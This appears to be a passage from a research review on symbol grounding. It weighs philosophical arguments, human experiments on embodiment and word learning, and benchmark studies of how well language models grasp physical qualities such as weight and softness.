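In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary of their paper, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that a more complicated chain of causes changes nothing. But Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything. They draw a comparison with cells in the visual cortex, which represent edges without understanding them. This answers the objection but makes their conclusion more modest. A network could have a state that refers to weight and still lack much of what people count as knowing what "heavy" means.

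#### Norms, digital worlds and borrowed meaning

Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that the symbol grounding problem does not apply to language models, and that pragmatic norms are all they need. On a view of this kind, a word has meaning because a community treats some uses of it as correct and others as mistakes, and it needs no further link to the world. For example, other speakers will correct someone who calls a feather heavy. One difficulty is that the norms for "heavy" also govern what people do, such as passing someone the heavier of two bags when asked, so a system limited to text can take part in only some of the practice.

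Ma and Narayanan accept that grounding is necessary but deny that it requires a body. They define intelligence by four abilities: motivation, prediction, understanding of causes and learning from experience. They argue that prediction doesn't need grounding but the other three do, and that a software agent can get this grounding from a digital environment where its actions have consistent consequences. They imagine an agent that tries to earn money online by selling code and data processing, finds out which work pays best and does more of it. This agent interacts with its environment without having a body, so the argument supports the need for interaction while rejecting the need for embodiment.

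Ma and Narayanan also concede that although a system could in theory learn physical intuition from images and sound, embodied experience "may be the only tractable way" to model it. This is close to saying that a body makes learning faster. The concession doesn't undermine their conclusion, because they don't count physical intuition as part of intelligence, but excluding it doesn't help answer whether understanding a word like "heavy" requires bodily experience.

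Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models get round the grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects connected by arrows, to compare two routes from a person's situation h to propositions about the world. In the first, the person consults texts and interprets them, and P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally informed person could reach this way. In the second, the person prompts a language model and interprets its output, which gives the set P_AI(h). The model is sound in that situation if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that its output supports only propositions that reliable texts also support. Any other proposition counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. A sound model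 can still be wrong, for example if it repeats an error about a statue's weight that appears in every reliable source.

The diagram has another arrow, for experience, which runs directly from people to the world, with no equivalent for the model. Floridi and colleagues assume this difference in drawing the diagram, so the mathematics expresses their view of language models without proving it. They largely agree on the facts with Coelho Mollo and Millière, who also trace a text-trained model's links to the world through human writers. The two groups disagree about whether a link that runs through other people can count as the model's own.

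### A system that has a scale but has never lifted anything

Suppose a language model has trained on everything ever written about "heavy". Whenever someone puts an object on a scale, the model receives the weight as a number. It has no arm and has never lifted anything. If one milk carton weighs 309 grams and another weighs 32, the model identifies the first as heavier and probably full, and it can calculate the force needed to hold each one. Because its training text describes the size-weight illusion, it can also predict which of two equally heavy boxes will feel heavier to a person.

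Lifting a carton of milk adds nothing to the scale's measurement of its mass, so anyone who thinks lifting supplies evidence has to name something the scale leaves out. Sloshing milk or a load at one end would affect how the carton feels to carry, but additional sensors could record both. The frisbee argument still has some force, because the scale weighs only what people choose to put on it. If the model could have someone pour out half the milk and weigh the carton again, it could test its own hypotheses through interaction, even without a body.

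Nothing this model can do would disprove the claim that lifting objects makes learning faster. The model learned by reading everything, so its abilities cannot show how much faster it would have learned if it had also lifted objects.

Bender and Koller would have to distinguish figures in an old table of weights from live scale readings. The figures in the table are just more form, but readings that arrive while people are calling the objects on the scale heavy or light connect those words to something outside language. The model might still miss what speakers intend. Someone who says "This is heavy" while carrying a wardrobe upstairs is usually asking for help, which a scale does not measure.

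For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the model's word may already refer to weight through text. Connecting a scale to a finished model adds nothing to its grounding, just as connecting SayCan's language model to a robot adds nothing to that model's grounding. Training that corrected the model's answers against the scale's readings would add something. Piantadosi and Hill could say that the model had much of the word's meaning before it was connected to the scale. On a view like Gubelmann's, the question is whether the model uses the word as competent speakers do. Ma and Narayanan could call the model grounded while doubting that it has physical intuition.

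The case is awkward for Floridi and colleagues because the scale's reading comes from the carton and no person wrote it. They could accept that the model has its own connection to the world, in which case not all of its meaning is borrowed. Or they could say that the number means something only to the people who built the scale and read the model's answers.

A follower of Barsalou has to say that the model lacks the bodily part of the concept, and then explain why the scale is not a sense organ, since muscles and skin also turn a load into signals. The best answer is probably that a load matters to a body because it tires the arm and upsets the balance. The model can describe these effects but does not undergo them, so a reading of 309 does not matter to it in those ways.

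Part of this disagreement is verbal. Two people could agree about every answer a model will give and every task it will fail, and still disagree about whether it "has the concept" or is "grounded", because they use those words differently. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an extreme case, in which an untrained network's weights happen to match a trained network's exactly. The two networks would behave identically, yet on their theory only the trained network's states refer to anything. No test of the networks' behavior could settle whether that is right.

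Other parts of the disagreement are factual. Lifting objects might lead a model to apply "heavy" differently to new objects, or to learn the word from fewer examples, and an experiment could detect either effect. Researchers could also give the model a robot arm. If it used a suitable grip and lift for an object described as "309 grams" on the first attempt, text and numbers would have been enough for at least one of the abilities that the concept supposedly includes. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a person who knows what "heavy" means may also misjudge the load when operating a crane for the first time.

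## Evidence from human learning and language comprehension

Whether handling things helps a child learn a word is a different question from whether an adult who already knows the word uses the brain's motor areas to understand it. An adult might have learned "heavy" by lifting things but now understand it without using those areas. Most experiments that people cite as evidence for the role of bodily experience tested adults on words they already knew.

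### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

*Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, describes the classic experiment with a passive control, which used kittens and involved no words. Held and Hein raised most of the kittens in darkness, then put them in pairs inside a drum with striped walls for three hours a day. In each of the ten pairs, one kitten walked in a harness while the other sat in a small gondola at the opposite end of a pivoted bar, so that the gondola copied the walker's movements. Both kittens received much the same images, but only the walker's images changed as a result of its own steps.

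The walkers learned to stretch out their paws as a surface approached and to blink at an oncoming object. When Held and Hein placed them on a bridge between a shallow drop and a deep one, both covered with glass, they always stepped down on the shallow side. The riders mostly failed to stretch out their paws or blink, and they chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After two days of moving freely in a lighted room, the riders behaved normally.

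All three tests required a kitten to respond to what it saw with the right movement. A kitten that was carried may have seen the drop without having learned how a drop should affect its steps, or it may have paid less attention to stripes it could not control. The experiment is good evidence that an animal learns to coordinate sight and movement by moving, which matters for affordances. It provides little evidence about whether a passive learner could attach a word to what it sees.

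### Toddlers holding the toys their parents name

The nearest evidence for word learning comes from studies in which Linda Smith, Chen Yu and their colleagues put head cameras on toddlers. In *A bottom-up view of toddler word learning*, Pereira, Smith and Yu (2014) recorded 12 toddlers aged 16 to 25 months playing with unfamiliar objects while a parent named the objects whenever it seemed natural. They then tested which names each child had learned and compared the camera images from around the time learned and unlearned names were spoken. They measured how large and central the named object was and how much other objects filled the view. When a child learned a name, the named object had usually had little competition from other objects in the child's view.

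In *Not your mother's view*, Smith, Yu and Pereira put cameras on toddlers and their parents and found that the toddler's view, unlike the parent's, often consisted of one object so close that it blocked the others. A child can produce this view by picking up a toy and looking at it. In other recordings of parents and toddlers at play, how long the child touched an object while the parent was naming it predicted learning.

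These researchers did not choose which toys a child held, so the child's interest could explain both the holding and the learning. Children can also single out an object by looking at it. According to *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* (2025), infants who hear a name during toy play tend to look at one object in view without exploring the others.

Even if holding an object does help, the proposed benefit is a better view at the right moment. The camera recorded that view, so a network trained on the footage, like the one that learned words from a single child's recordings, would receive it too. The toddler studies therefore support the claim that acting speeds up learning by improving what the learner sees, but not the claim that handling objects provides information no camera could record. To support the second claim, the children would have had to learn words such as "heavy" and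 "soft" rather than the names of toys.

In experiments with adults, researchers can choose which movements learners make. *Dynamics of language grounding* (Kogan, Birba and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which adults learned words of a foreign or invented language while making a gesture that matched each word's meaning. They remembered these words better, sometimes after only eight hours of practice, and in one study the advantage was still there 14 months later. However, watching someone else make a matching movement also helped. These learners were also attaching new labels to things they could already name in their own language, so the gestures improved their memory for labels, which is a smaller achievement than learning what "heavy" means in the first place.

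### A sweater full of leaves

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) tested whether adults' understanding of sentences depends on affordances or on which words tend to occur together. They wrote 18 short scenarios, such as one about a camper who has forgotten her pillow. In one ending she fills an old sweater with leaves, in another with water, and in a third with clothes. Twenty-four students rated how much sense each ending made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7.

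To represent the rival account, Glenberg and Robertson used Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a method from the 1990s that represents each word by a few hundred numbers calculated from how often it appears in different texts. It measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The key words had an average similarity of 0.06 in both the workable but unusual endings ("pillow" and "leaves") and the unworkable endings ("pillow" and "water"). LSA therefore could not separate the two kinds of ending, although the students did so easily. Students who judged sense before anything else gave the unusual endings an average of 4.32, the unworkable ones 1.31, and the conventional ones, like the one with clothes, 6.10.

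A second experiment, with 40 students, ruled out the possibility that the unworkable objects were just odder by using each object in both a sensible and a nonsensical scenario. For someone on her hands and knees, scraping beer stains off a floor tile makes sense and scraping them off a ceiling tile does not. When she reaches up with a broom, the ceiling tile is the sensible one. The LSA similarities were again nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.30, but Glenberg and Robertson report that people in all their experiments could easily tell sense from nonsense.

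The experiments show that people use knowledge of what objects can do and that LSA lacked it, but not where people got that knowledge. Glenberg and Robertson doubted that their students had ever used a newspaper as a scarf, another of their examples, and suggested that people work out such uses from what they have perceived. But someone could also know from reading that water soaks through wool. The comparison with LSA is also dated. LSA represents a sentence by averaging its words, so it cannot capture which object a person uses for which purpose. Its failure is no evidence that networks that process words in order and in context would fail too.

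### Moving towards and away from the body

In 2002 Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported a more direct sign that the motor system takes part in understanding. People read sentences describing movement towards them, such as "Art handed you the pen", or away from them, such as "You handed Art the pen". To answer that a sentence made sense, they released a middle button and pressed one either nearer to the body or further from it. If understanding the sentence involves partly re-enacting the transfer, a hand movement in the same direction should start sooner. In the first experiment, with 35 people, responses were 155 milliseconds faster when the directions matched than when they didn't, with an average response time of 1,766 milliseconds. In another of their experiments the difference was 170 milliseconds. This became known as the action-sentence compatibility effect, or ACE, and for years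 it was among the most cited results in favour of embodied theories of language.

The action-sentence compatibility effect did not replicate in a large study. In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) had 18 laboratories run the same procedure, after preregistering the analysis and the decision to treat any effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible. Glenberg and Kaschak were both co-authors. The laboratories recruited 1,492 people, of whom 1,278 remained after exclusions. In the 12 laboratories with native English speakers, people took an average of 1,935 milliseconds to start moving whether or not the sentence matched the movement. No laboratory found a significant effect. The result was the same in the six laboratories with non-native speakers, although many sentences were excluded there because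 people misjudged them too often.

Defenders of the effect have questioned the procedure. Participants listened to each sentence while the colour of a square indicated which button to use, and the colour could change from one trial to the next. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (2023) adds that individual scores in almost every laboratory formed two clusters, one above zero and one below, so an average of zero might conceal two opposite effects. But the theory predicted faster responses, and anyone who now expects both effects has to predict beforehand which people will show which. Other procedures have also failed to produce the effect. Morey and colleagues describe nine experiments by another researcher, eight of which found no effect, including two that closely copied the 2002 original.

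Even a reliable ACE might not have shown that people re-enact the events that sentences describe. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that the sentences often end in phrases such as "to you" or "to Andy". People may have responded only to the direction in those phrases.

Morey and colleagues conclude that their result undermines this kind of experiment but does not affect other evidence, such as brain imaging. That seems right, though it means relying more on that other evidence.

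### Pillows, tool chests and identical boxes

*Language and Embodiment* (Scorolli, 2009) describes one such experiment, on weight. Scorolli, Anna Borghi and Glenberg had 18 students listen to an instruction to move a light object, such as a pillow, or a heavy one, such as a tool chest, from the ground to a table. Each student then used both hands to lift one of two identical-looking white boxes, one weighing 3 kilograms and the other 12. Cameras recorded how soon after the grasp the hand and elbow reached their first peak of speed.

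If people only took the sentence as a hint about the box's weight, hearing about a tool chest should make them pull harder and reach the peak sooner, whichever box they had. Scorolli contrasted this with a model in which the brain combines several motor programs, each suited to a different load, and understanding a sentence about a pillow occupies the light-load program. In her example, the light box needs a force of 2 units and the heavy box 5, and a person who cannot tell which box is coming applies the average, 3.5. When the light-load program is occupied, the average of the remaining programs rises to 4.14. When the heavy-load program is occupied, it falls to 2.86. A person lifting the light box is therefore off by 2.14 units after hearing about a pillow, compared with 0.86 after hearing about a tool chest, and takes longer to correct the force. The pattern reverses for the heavy box.

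The students were slower when the sentence and the box matched, as the second model predicts. The finding is interesting because nobody could see the weight, so the sentence had to affect a hidden property of the lift. But it comes from only 18 people, who heard each of 12 sentences once, and Morey and colleagues warn that too few sentences may be one reason the ACE was so unreliable. A match was also supposed to speed people up in the ACE, but it slowed them down here. Each result has its own explanation, but if a match can either help or hinder, almost any difference can count as support. The sentences also work only on people who already know that pillows are light, however they learned it.

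### Whether motor activity is part of understanding

Brain recordings can measure responses to language without relying on how fast participants press a button. *Effects of implied physical effort in sensory-motor and pre-frontal cortex* (2010) reports that brain responses to a sentence reflect the physical effort it implies. The cognitive scientists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that such activity may follow understanding without being part of it. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard the bell, but salivating was not how they recognised it. Similarly, a person might first understand "kick" and only then activate the brain areas that control the leg, because the concept is linked to the motor system.

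One reply relies on when motor activity occurs. Kogan and colleagues set the boundary at roughly 200 milliseconds after a word begins, reasoning that later activity probably comes after the brain has started to retrieve the word's meaning. Some studies find motor effects only at 300 to 500 milliseconds, which is consistent with Mahon and Caramazza's account. Others, which measure the brain's magnetic fields, find that action words activate motor areas between about 80 and 200 milliseconds. This early activity makes it harder to argue that the motor system responds only after comprehension, but it doesn't show that people would understand the word less well without it.

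Studies of brain damage and stimulation come closer to testing that. Parkinson's disease affects the brain's motor circuits, and patients can be slow with verbs for bodily actions even when they have no difficulty with abstract verbs. Kogan and colleagues report that this deficit does not depend on general mental decline. They also cite a study in which stimulating the motor cortex improved patients' handling of action concepts. But Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, note that such diseases usually damage more than the motor system, and that stimulating the motor cortex also affects the visual areas connected to it. They describe a patient, J.R., whose motor areas wasted away over three years but who still recognised actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people.

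Experience with particular actions has mixed effects on language comprehension. In the studies that Kogan and colleagues review, expert volleyball players understood the verbs of their sport faster and more accurately than amateurs and fans did. But in hockey, fans shared the experts' advantage over novices, so watching the sport may be enough to gain it. Four days of video games that required whole-body movement made people worse at understanding texts about action.

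Kogan and colleagues conclude that embodied systems are neither sufficient for meaning nor superfluous to it, and that researchers should ask when and how much they contribute. This is a fair summary of the current evidence, though a little generous to the embodied side. The review covers the failed ACE replication in half a sentence, although several of the behavioural findings it cites come from similar reaction-time tasks. The evidence that embodied systems contribute to meaning is also strongest for verbs of bodily movement, and weaker for an adjective like "heavy".

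### People born without hands

If understanding an action requires re-enacting it, people who have never been able to perform it should have trouble understanding it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested eight people born with missing or severely shortened arms and a comparison group of 27 others. Four of the eight had no hands, and one had working hands attached just below the shoulders. Participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing a guitar, in clips that grew longer step by step until they could name the action. The group with atypical arms needed a median of 4.3 steps and the comparison group 4.7, so a lifetime without the relevant movements had not made the actions harder to recognize.

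The researchers then showed videos in which an actor appeared only as 12 moving dots. The seven participants who had legs, out of eight, recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 other actions, compared with 14 and 17 in the comparison group. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions in ordinary videos. After an earlier study with five of these people, Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded that the visual system alone could recognise actions even from dots, but they changed their minds after testing the larger group. They now think that covert imitation helps when the picture is poor, perhaps by keeping a movement in memory for longer.

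Their result fits the possibility that re-enactment is useful for a task without being necessary. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) distinguishes this from two others, that re-enactment is necessary and that it is neither necessary nor useful. Re-enactment can also be absent where it seems obviously present. People take longer to say whether a picture shows a left or a right hand if the posture would be uncomfortable to adopt, which seems to show that they imagine moving their own hand. However, *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports the same pattern in a man born without arms.

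Vannuscorps and Caramazza also cite findings that support Mahon and Caramazza's case. When people born without arms watch hand actions, they activate brain areas that control the mouth and legs. This activity can't be a copy of the hand movement, but we would expect it if observers first recognised the action and then called up their own way of doing it.

All of these people had some experience of objects. Those with legs or partial arms could push, carry and hold things, and felt the loads. Their performance counts against the need for one particular set of movements, but some kind of interaction may still be necessary.

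### What people born blind know about colour and appearance

Touch cannot reveal colour, so people blind from birth have to learn about it mostly from what others say, and they learn a great deal. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) reports that blind and sighted adults judge the similarity in meaning of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically, and that blind children use "look", "see" and colour words appropriately. Blind adults also don't seem to treat such words as purely abstract, since their brains respond differently to "rainbow" and "freedom". Their brains also respond differently to "rainbow" and "rain", which they can feel. Many know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper* (2023).

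The gaps are informative too. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about objects whose colour has no function. People have reasons to mention that a stop sign is red, and a mug could be any colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when asked to sort them into groups. In another, both blind and sighted people judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. (Since a cow outweighs most bears, it isn't obvious that the sighted group knew more.)

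These findings count against the view that a person must have sensed a property to use words for it competently. They provide less support for the view that text is enough, because a blind child learning "red", like a person reading about electrons, already knows many other words from experience, while a language model trained only on text does not. Blind people also lift things, so the equivalent case for "heavy" would be a person who had never felt the weight of an object.

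### Learning a word and understanding it later

Glenberg and Robertson's ratings, the ACE, the lifting experiment and the brain studies of action words all concern how people understand words they already know. Even if all of these effects were large and reliable, they would not show that lifting is necessary for learning "heavy", because the participants had also spent years hearing and reading the word and watching other people struggle with heavy things. The failure of the ACE is not evidence about learning either, because a child might need to lift things to learn the word but not need the motor system to understand it as an adult.

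The studies of learning found that movement can train kittens to act on what they see, that toddlers tend to get clearer views of a named object when they handle it, and that adults remember a new label better when they practise a fitting gesture. Other studies examined what blind people learn without sight. None of them compared people who learned words for weight or softness by handling objects with matched learners who were given the same words but only watched. That comparison is nearly impossible with children, who have lifted and squeezed things for months before they say their first word.

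## What text-trained models already know about physical qualities

A language model trained only on text has never lifted or squeezed anything, so whatever it gets right about heavy and soft things, it learned from words. Studies of children cannot provide such a learner. The model is not a matched control for a child, however, because it was trained on far more language than any child will hear.

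Researchers can test what a text-trained model knows about physical qualities without giving it a body. They can ask it which of two objects is heavier, have it rate how strongly words involve each sense, ask it for an open-ended list of properties, or compare how two models arrange the same concepts. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Which of two things is heavier

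In *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) built VEC, a benchmark of simple comparisons. For mass, they wrote 654 statements about pairs drawn from 56 everyday objects, from a 12-gram Lego brick to a 1.2-kilogram drill. The objects in each pair differed by more than a pound (about 450 grams). For hardness, they used the Mohs scale, which geologists use for minerals. One item is about whether pearl is softer than glass, which nobody could tell by squeezing them.

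Li and colleagues tested text-only models by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to a true sentence and to the same sentence with the opposite adjective. OPT-175B, a large model of the time, was right 85% of the time about what objects are made of, 57.3% of the time about hardness, and only 50.2% of the time about mass, where guessing gives 50%. BLIP, a much smaller model trained on captioned pictures, scored 83.9% on mass and 56.9% on hardness, though it too received only text during the test.

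These models differ in many ways besides the pictures. For a fairer test of what images add to text, Li and colleagues also trained three small networks of similar design on the same captions and gave the pictures to only one, which was built like the image-and-text model CLIP. That network scored 67.5% on mass, while the other two scored 50.7% and 50.0%. On hardness it scored 62.2%, against 50.9% and 50.0%.

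The scoring was less fair. For CLIP models, Li and colleagues checked which object's description lay closer to a phrase such as "a photo of a heavy object", and reported the score for the adjective that worked best. One standard CLIP model scored 65.2% with "heavy" but 35.6% with "light-weight", so the heavier object was usually closer to both phrases. The ambiguity of "light" may explain this, since "light-weight" also brought up pictures of lamps and pale colours. But a model that had learned what both words mean should not place the same objects near both.

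Later models do far better on questions of this kind. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions, including 100 about touch that cover weight, hardness and elasticity. One asks which of four fruits has the roughest skin. On the questions about touch, sound, taste and smell together, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, scored 91 to 92%, and people scored 88%. On the visual questions, the best model scored only 61% and people scored 85%, but many of those questions required imagining a shape folded or a numeral rotated, which tests spatial reasoning more than knowledge of how things look.

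Yang and colleagues also compared four text-only models with versions that had received further training on images. The image-trained versions scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average, and one of them did slightly worse on the non-visual questions. The gain from images was much larger in VEC, probably because the only text used to train its small networks was captions, while the models in the later study had already been trained on an enormous amount of text before they received any images. Images may teach a model that drills are heavier than Lego bricks, but a model can also learn this from enough text.

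### Ratings by sense and body part

Sensorimotor norms are people's ratings of how strongly a word's meaning involves each sense and each part of the body. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated nearly 40,000 English words from 0 to 5. Some rated how much they experience what the word refers to by touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight or sensations inside the body. Others rated how much they experience it through actions of the hand and arm, foot and leg, torso, mouth and throat, or the rest of the head. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 words on scales that name no sense or body part, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete something is. Size is one of these scales, so studies that use both sets count "how big" as non-sensorimotor.

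In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, using about 4,442 words that appear in both sets. The ChatGPT models repeatedly responded that they had no body, so the researchers changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience". With this wording, the models were predicting people's ratings rather than reporting any experience of their own.

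GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. To judge whether such correlations are low, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared them with the agreement between individual people. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the Glasgow scales (four models on seven scales), they found no sign that the model agreed with people less than people agree with one another. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on the body parts.

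All six successes on senses and body parts came from GPT-4. On touch and on hand and arm actions, the scales closest to "soft" and "heavy", GPT-4's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings better than those people's ratings agreed with each other. This is less impressive than it sounds because one person's ratings are erratic, so a model that predicts the average rating will agree with each person better than another person does. Still, GPT-4 had no obvious deficit on the scales where a lack of hands should matter most.

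The researchers also compared which words the models' and people's ratings placed close together, for example whether "pasta" was closer to "noodles" than to "roses". For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people fell by only about 0.02 from the non-sensorimotor scales to the senses, then by about another 0.2 for the body parts. For the two Google models, it fell by about 0.23 for the senses and did not fall further for the body parts.

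Xu, Peng and colleagues count GPT-4 and Gemini as models trained on images as well as text, so GPT-4's success does not contradict their claim about text alone. They also tested whether images explain that success. For each of the 18 scales, they correlated people's ratings with people's ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easily people can imagine something and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 improved more over GPT-3.5 on scales that correlated more strongly with sight, and this relation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement. It accounted for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Touch ratings also correlate fairly strongly with sight ratings, and touch was among the scales that improved.

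But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than image training, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model to separate the causes, as the researchers acknowledge. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) tested other models on the same norms and found that those trained on images rated words for sight no better than the rest. This result and the small gain in Yang and colleagues' matched pairs make it doubtful that images explain most of GPT-4's advantage.

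Size and general ability explain more. In an example from Conde and colleagues, people rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste, GPT-4o rated it 4.49, and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B rated it 0.01. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) likewise found that larger GPT models gave ratings closer to people's, though GPT-4o rated words higher than people do for hearing, touch and internal sensations.

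*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) has the newest results. It compared 21 models' ratings of 751 nouns on 14 scales with a different set of human ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76; the highest achievable was about 0.87. The table gives the results for five senses or sensory qualities and the one movement scale, alongside the results of a separate listing test.

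| Model | Rating: senses | Rating: movement | Listing: abstract words | Listing: concrete words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The weakness on the senses has largely disappeared in the bigger models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the correlation rises from −0.09 in the smallest model to 0.70 in the largest. The same is not true of movement, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 and the best score, 0.69, came from the mid-sized Gemma 3 12B. This fits the earlier finding that models agree with people least about actions. However, the movement result rests on a single scale, and a model that interpreted the question differently from the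 human raters would score badly regardless of what it had learned about movement.

### Properties that come to mind

A rating question names the quality, so the model only has to judge how much it applies. In the listing test, Chlapanis and colleagues gave each model abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each, as psychologists had earlier asked people. Another language model then sorted each answer into one of four categories: sensing and moving, emotions and internal states, social matters, and verbal association. For each category, the researchers correlated the model's share of answers with people's share across the nouns.

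Across 293 nouns, no model's average correlation passed 0.38, although two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different categories, the best model score was 0.37, compared with a human figure of 0.92. Larger models did no better than small ones. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned sensing and movement roughly as often as people did, but for different words.

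The gap remains after the obvious objections are addressed. Sorting the answers is partly subjective, and two human coders agreed on only 69% of them, but using their sorting instead of the model's changed the average correlation by about 0.01. Running one model 100 times instead of 10 raised its score by a similar amount. In the first experiment, people responded to German words and the models to English translations, which could account for some of the difference, but the second experiment used different words and people and produced similar results.

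The main results concern abstract words, so it is less clear how much they apply to "heavy" or "soft". In the second experiment, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53 on 119 concrete words, well below the human figure of 0.92, although Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. The categories in that experiment also do not separate touch or movement from an object's other properties, so the scores cannot show whether the models leave out what people learn with their hands.

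On the 93 words in both tests, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. When asked, they can evidently say how much a word has to do with the senses, but they don't bring it up the way people do. Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two small Gemma models and isolated patterns of activity, called features, whose strength followed people's ratings. On some scales, including sensory ones, a feature matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did, so a poor rating is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

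### What agreement with people's ratings can show

Training a language model on people's ratings of words can improve its own ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words, without connecting it to a camera or any other sensor, and tested it on 1,572 other words. The correlation between the model's arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72, and the correlation for touch ratings alone rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

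The training also carried over to material it had not covered. A version trained only on Dutch words, and only on ratings of the senses, reached 0.58 on English words and improved on actions as well. But a version trained on Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about perception barely improved at rating. This suggests that much of the gain came from learning how people use the scales, rather than from new knowledge about touch. (The comparison is uneven, since the questions supplied 800 training examples and the English ratings nearly 26,000.)

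High agreement with the norms, then, does not show that a model has sensed anything or needs to. The ratings used in training came from people with bodies, so the model's success is borrowed in Floridi and colleagues' sense. But it is also modest evidence for the value of written measurements. If a robot's ratings became more like people's after a month of lifting things, the experimenters would have to show that training on a few thousand numbers in a text file could not have produced the same improvement.

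Using the norms to test the meaning of "heavy" has a more basic problem. They record how strongly a word involves touch or the hands, which may be the same for "heavy" and "light". A model could match people's ratings for both words and still call feathers heavy and anvils light. Asking which of two objects is heavier would reveal that mistake, so comparison questions are better evidence of whether a model knows which end of the scale "heavy" refers to.

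Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.01 for the taste of a lemon, although its training text almost certainly included the fact that lemons are sour. It probably failed to connect that fact with the question. The ratings can still show where to investigate further. In two studies with different words and scales, models agreed with people least about actions, which is where we would expect a gap if some concepts must be learned by doing. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest either that people seldom describe their movements in writing or that action concepts depend on having a body. Better descriptions would solve the first problem, but the ratings cannot establish which explanation is correct.

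All of these tests, moreover, ask about kinds of things, not about a particular object such as a sealed carton.

### How models arrange concepts

Researchers can also compare the vectors a model uses to represent concepts, without prompting it, to see which concepts are close together. This works poorly for single words. Yang and colleagues tested whether sensory adjectives were closer to a synonym than to an opposite, and in the best model they were only 72% of the time. In several models, "dry" was closer to "wet" than to "waterless", because opposites appear in the same sentences.

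In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B a few dozen definitions with the matching words, then a new definition, and recorded the model's internal state just before it produced a word. With 24 examples, the model named the right concept 89% of the time. This version of the model had been trained only to predict text, which makes it a fairer test of Bender and Koller's argument than any chatbot.

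The researchers used these internal states to calculate where each concept falls on a scale for its kind, such as animals by size or by speed, and compared the results with people's ratings. The median correlation across 52 combinations of kind and quality was 0.82. These scales are closer to how people use "big" than the Glasgow scale is, because they compare an animal with other animals. Xu, Zhang and colleagues see the result as support for conceptual-role theories of meaning.

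Models matched people's judgments less well when people had judged from pictures. When people see three objects and pick the odd one out, they disagree often enough that even a perfect model would match only about 68% of their choices. LLaMA3-70B's representations matched 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. They failed most often when people had chosen by colour or texture. People also learn texture by touch, so this is one of the few cases where a gap in a model's concepts corresponds to a sense it lacks, although sight alone could fill the gap in this task.

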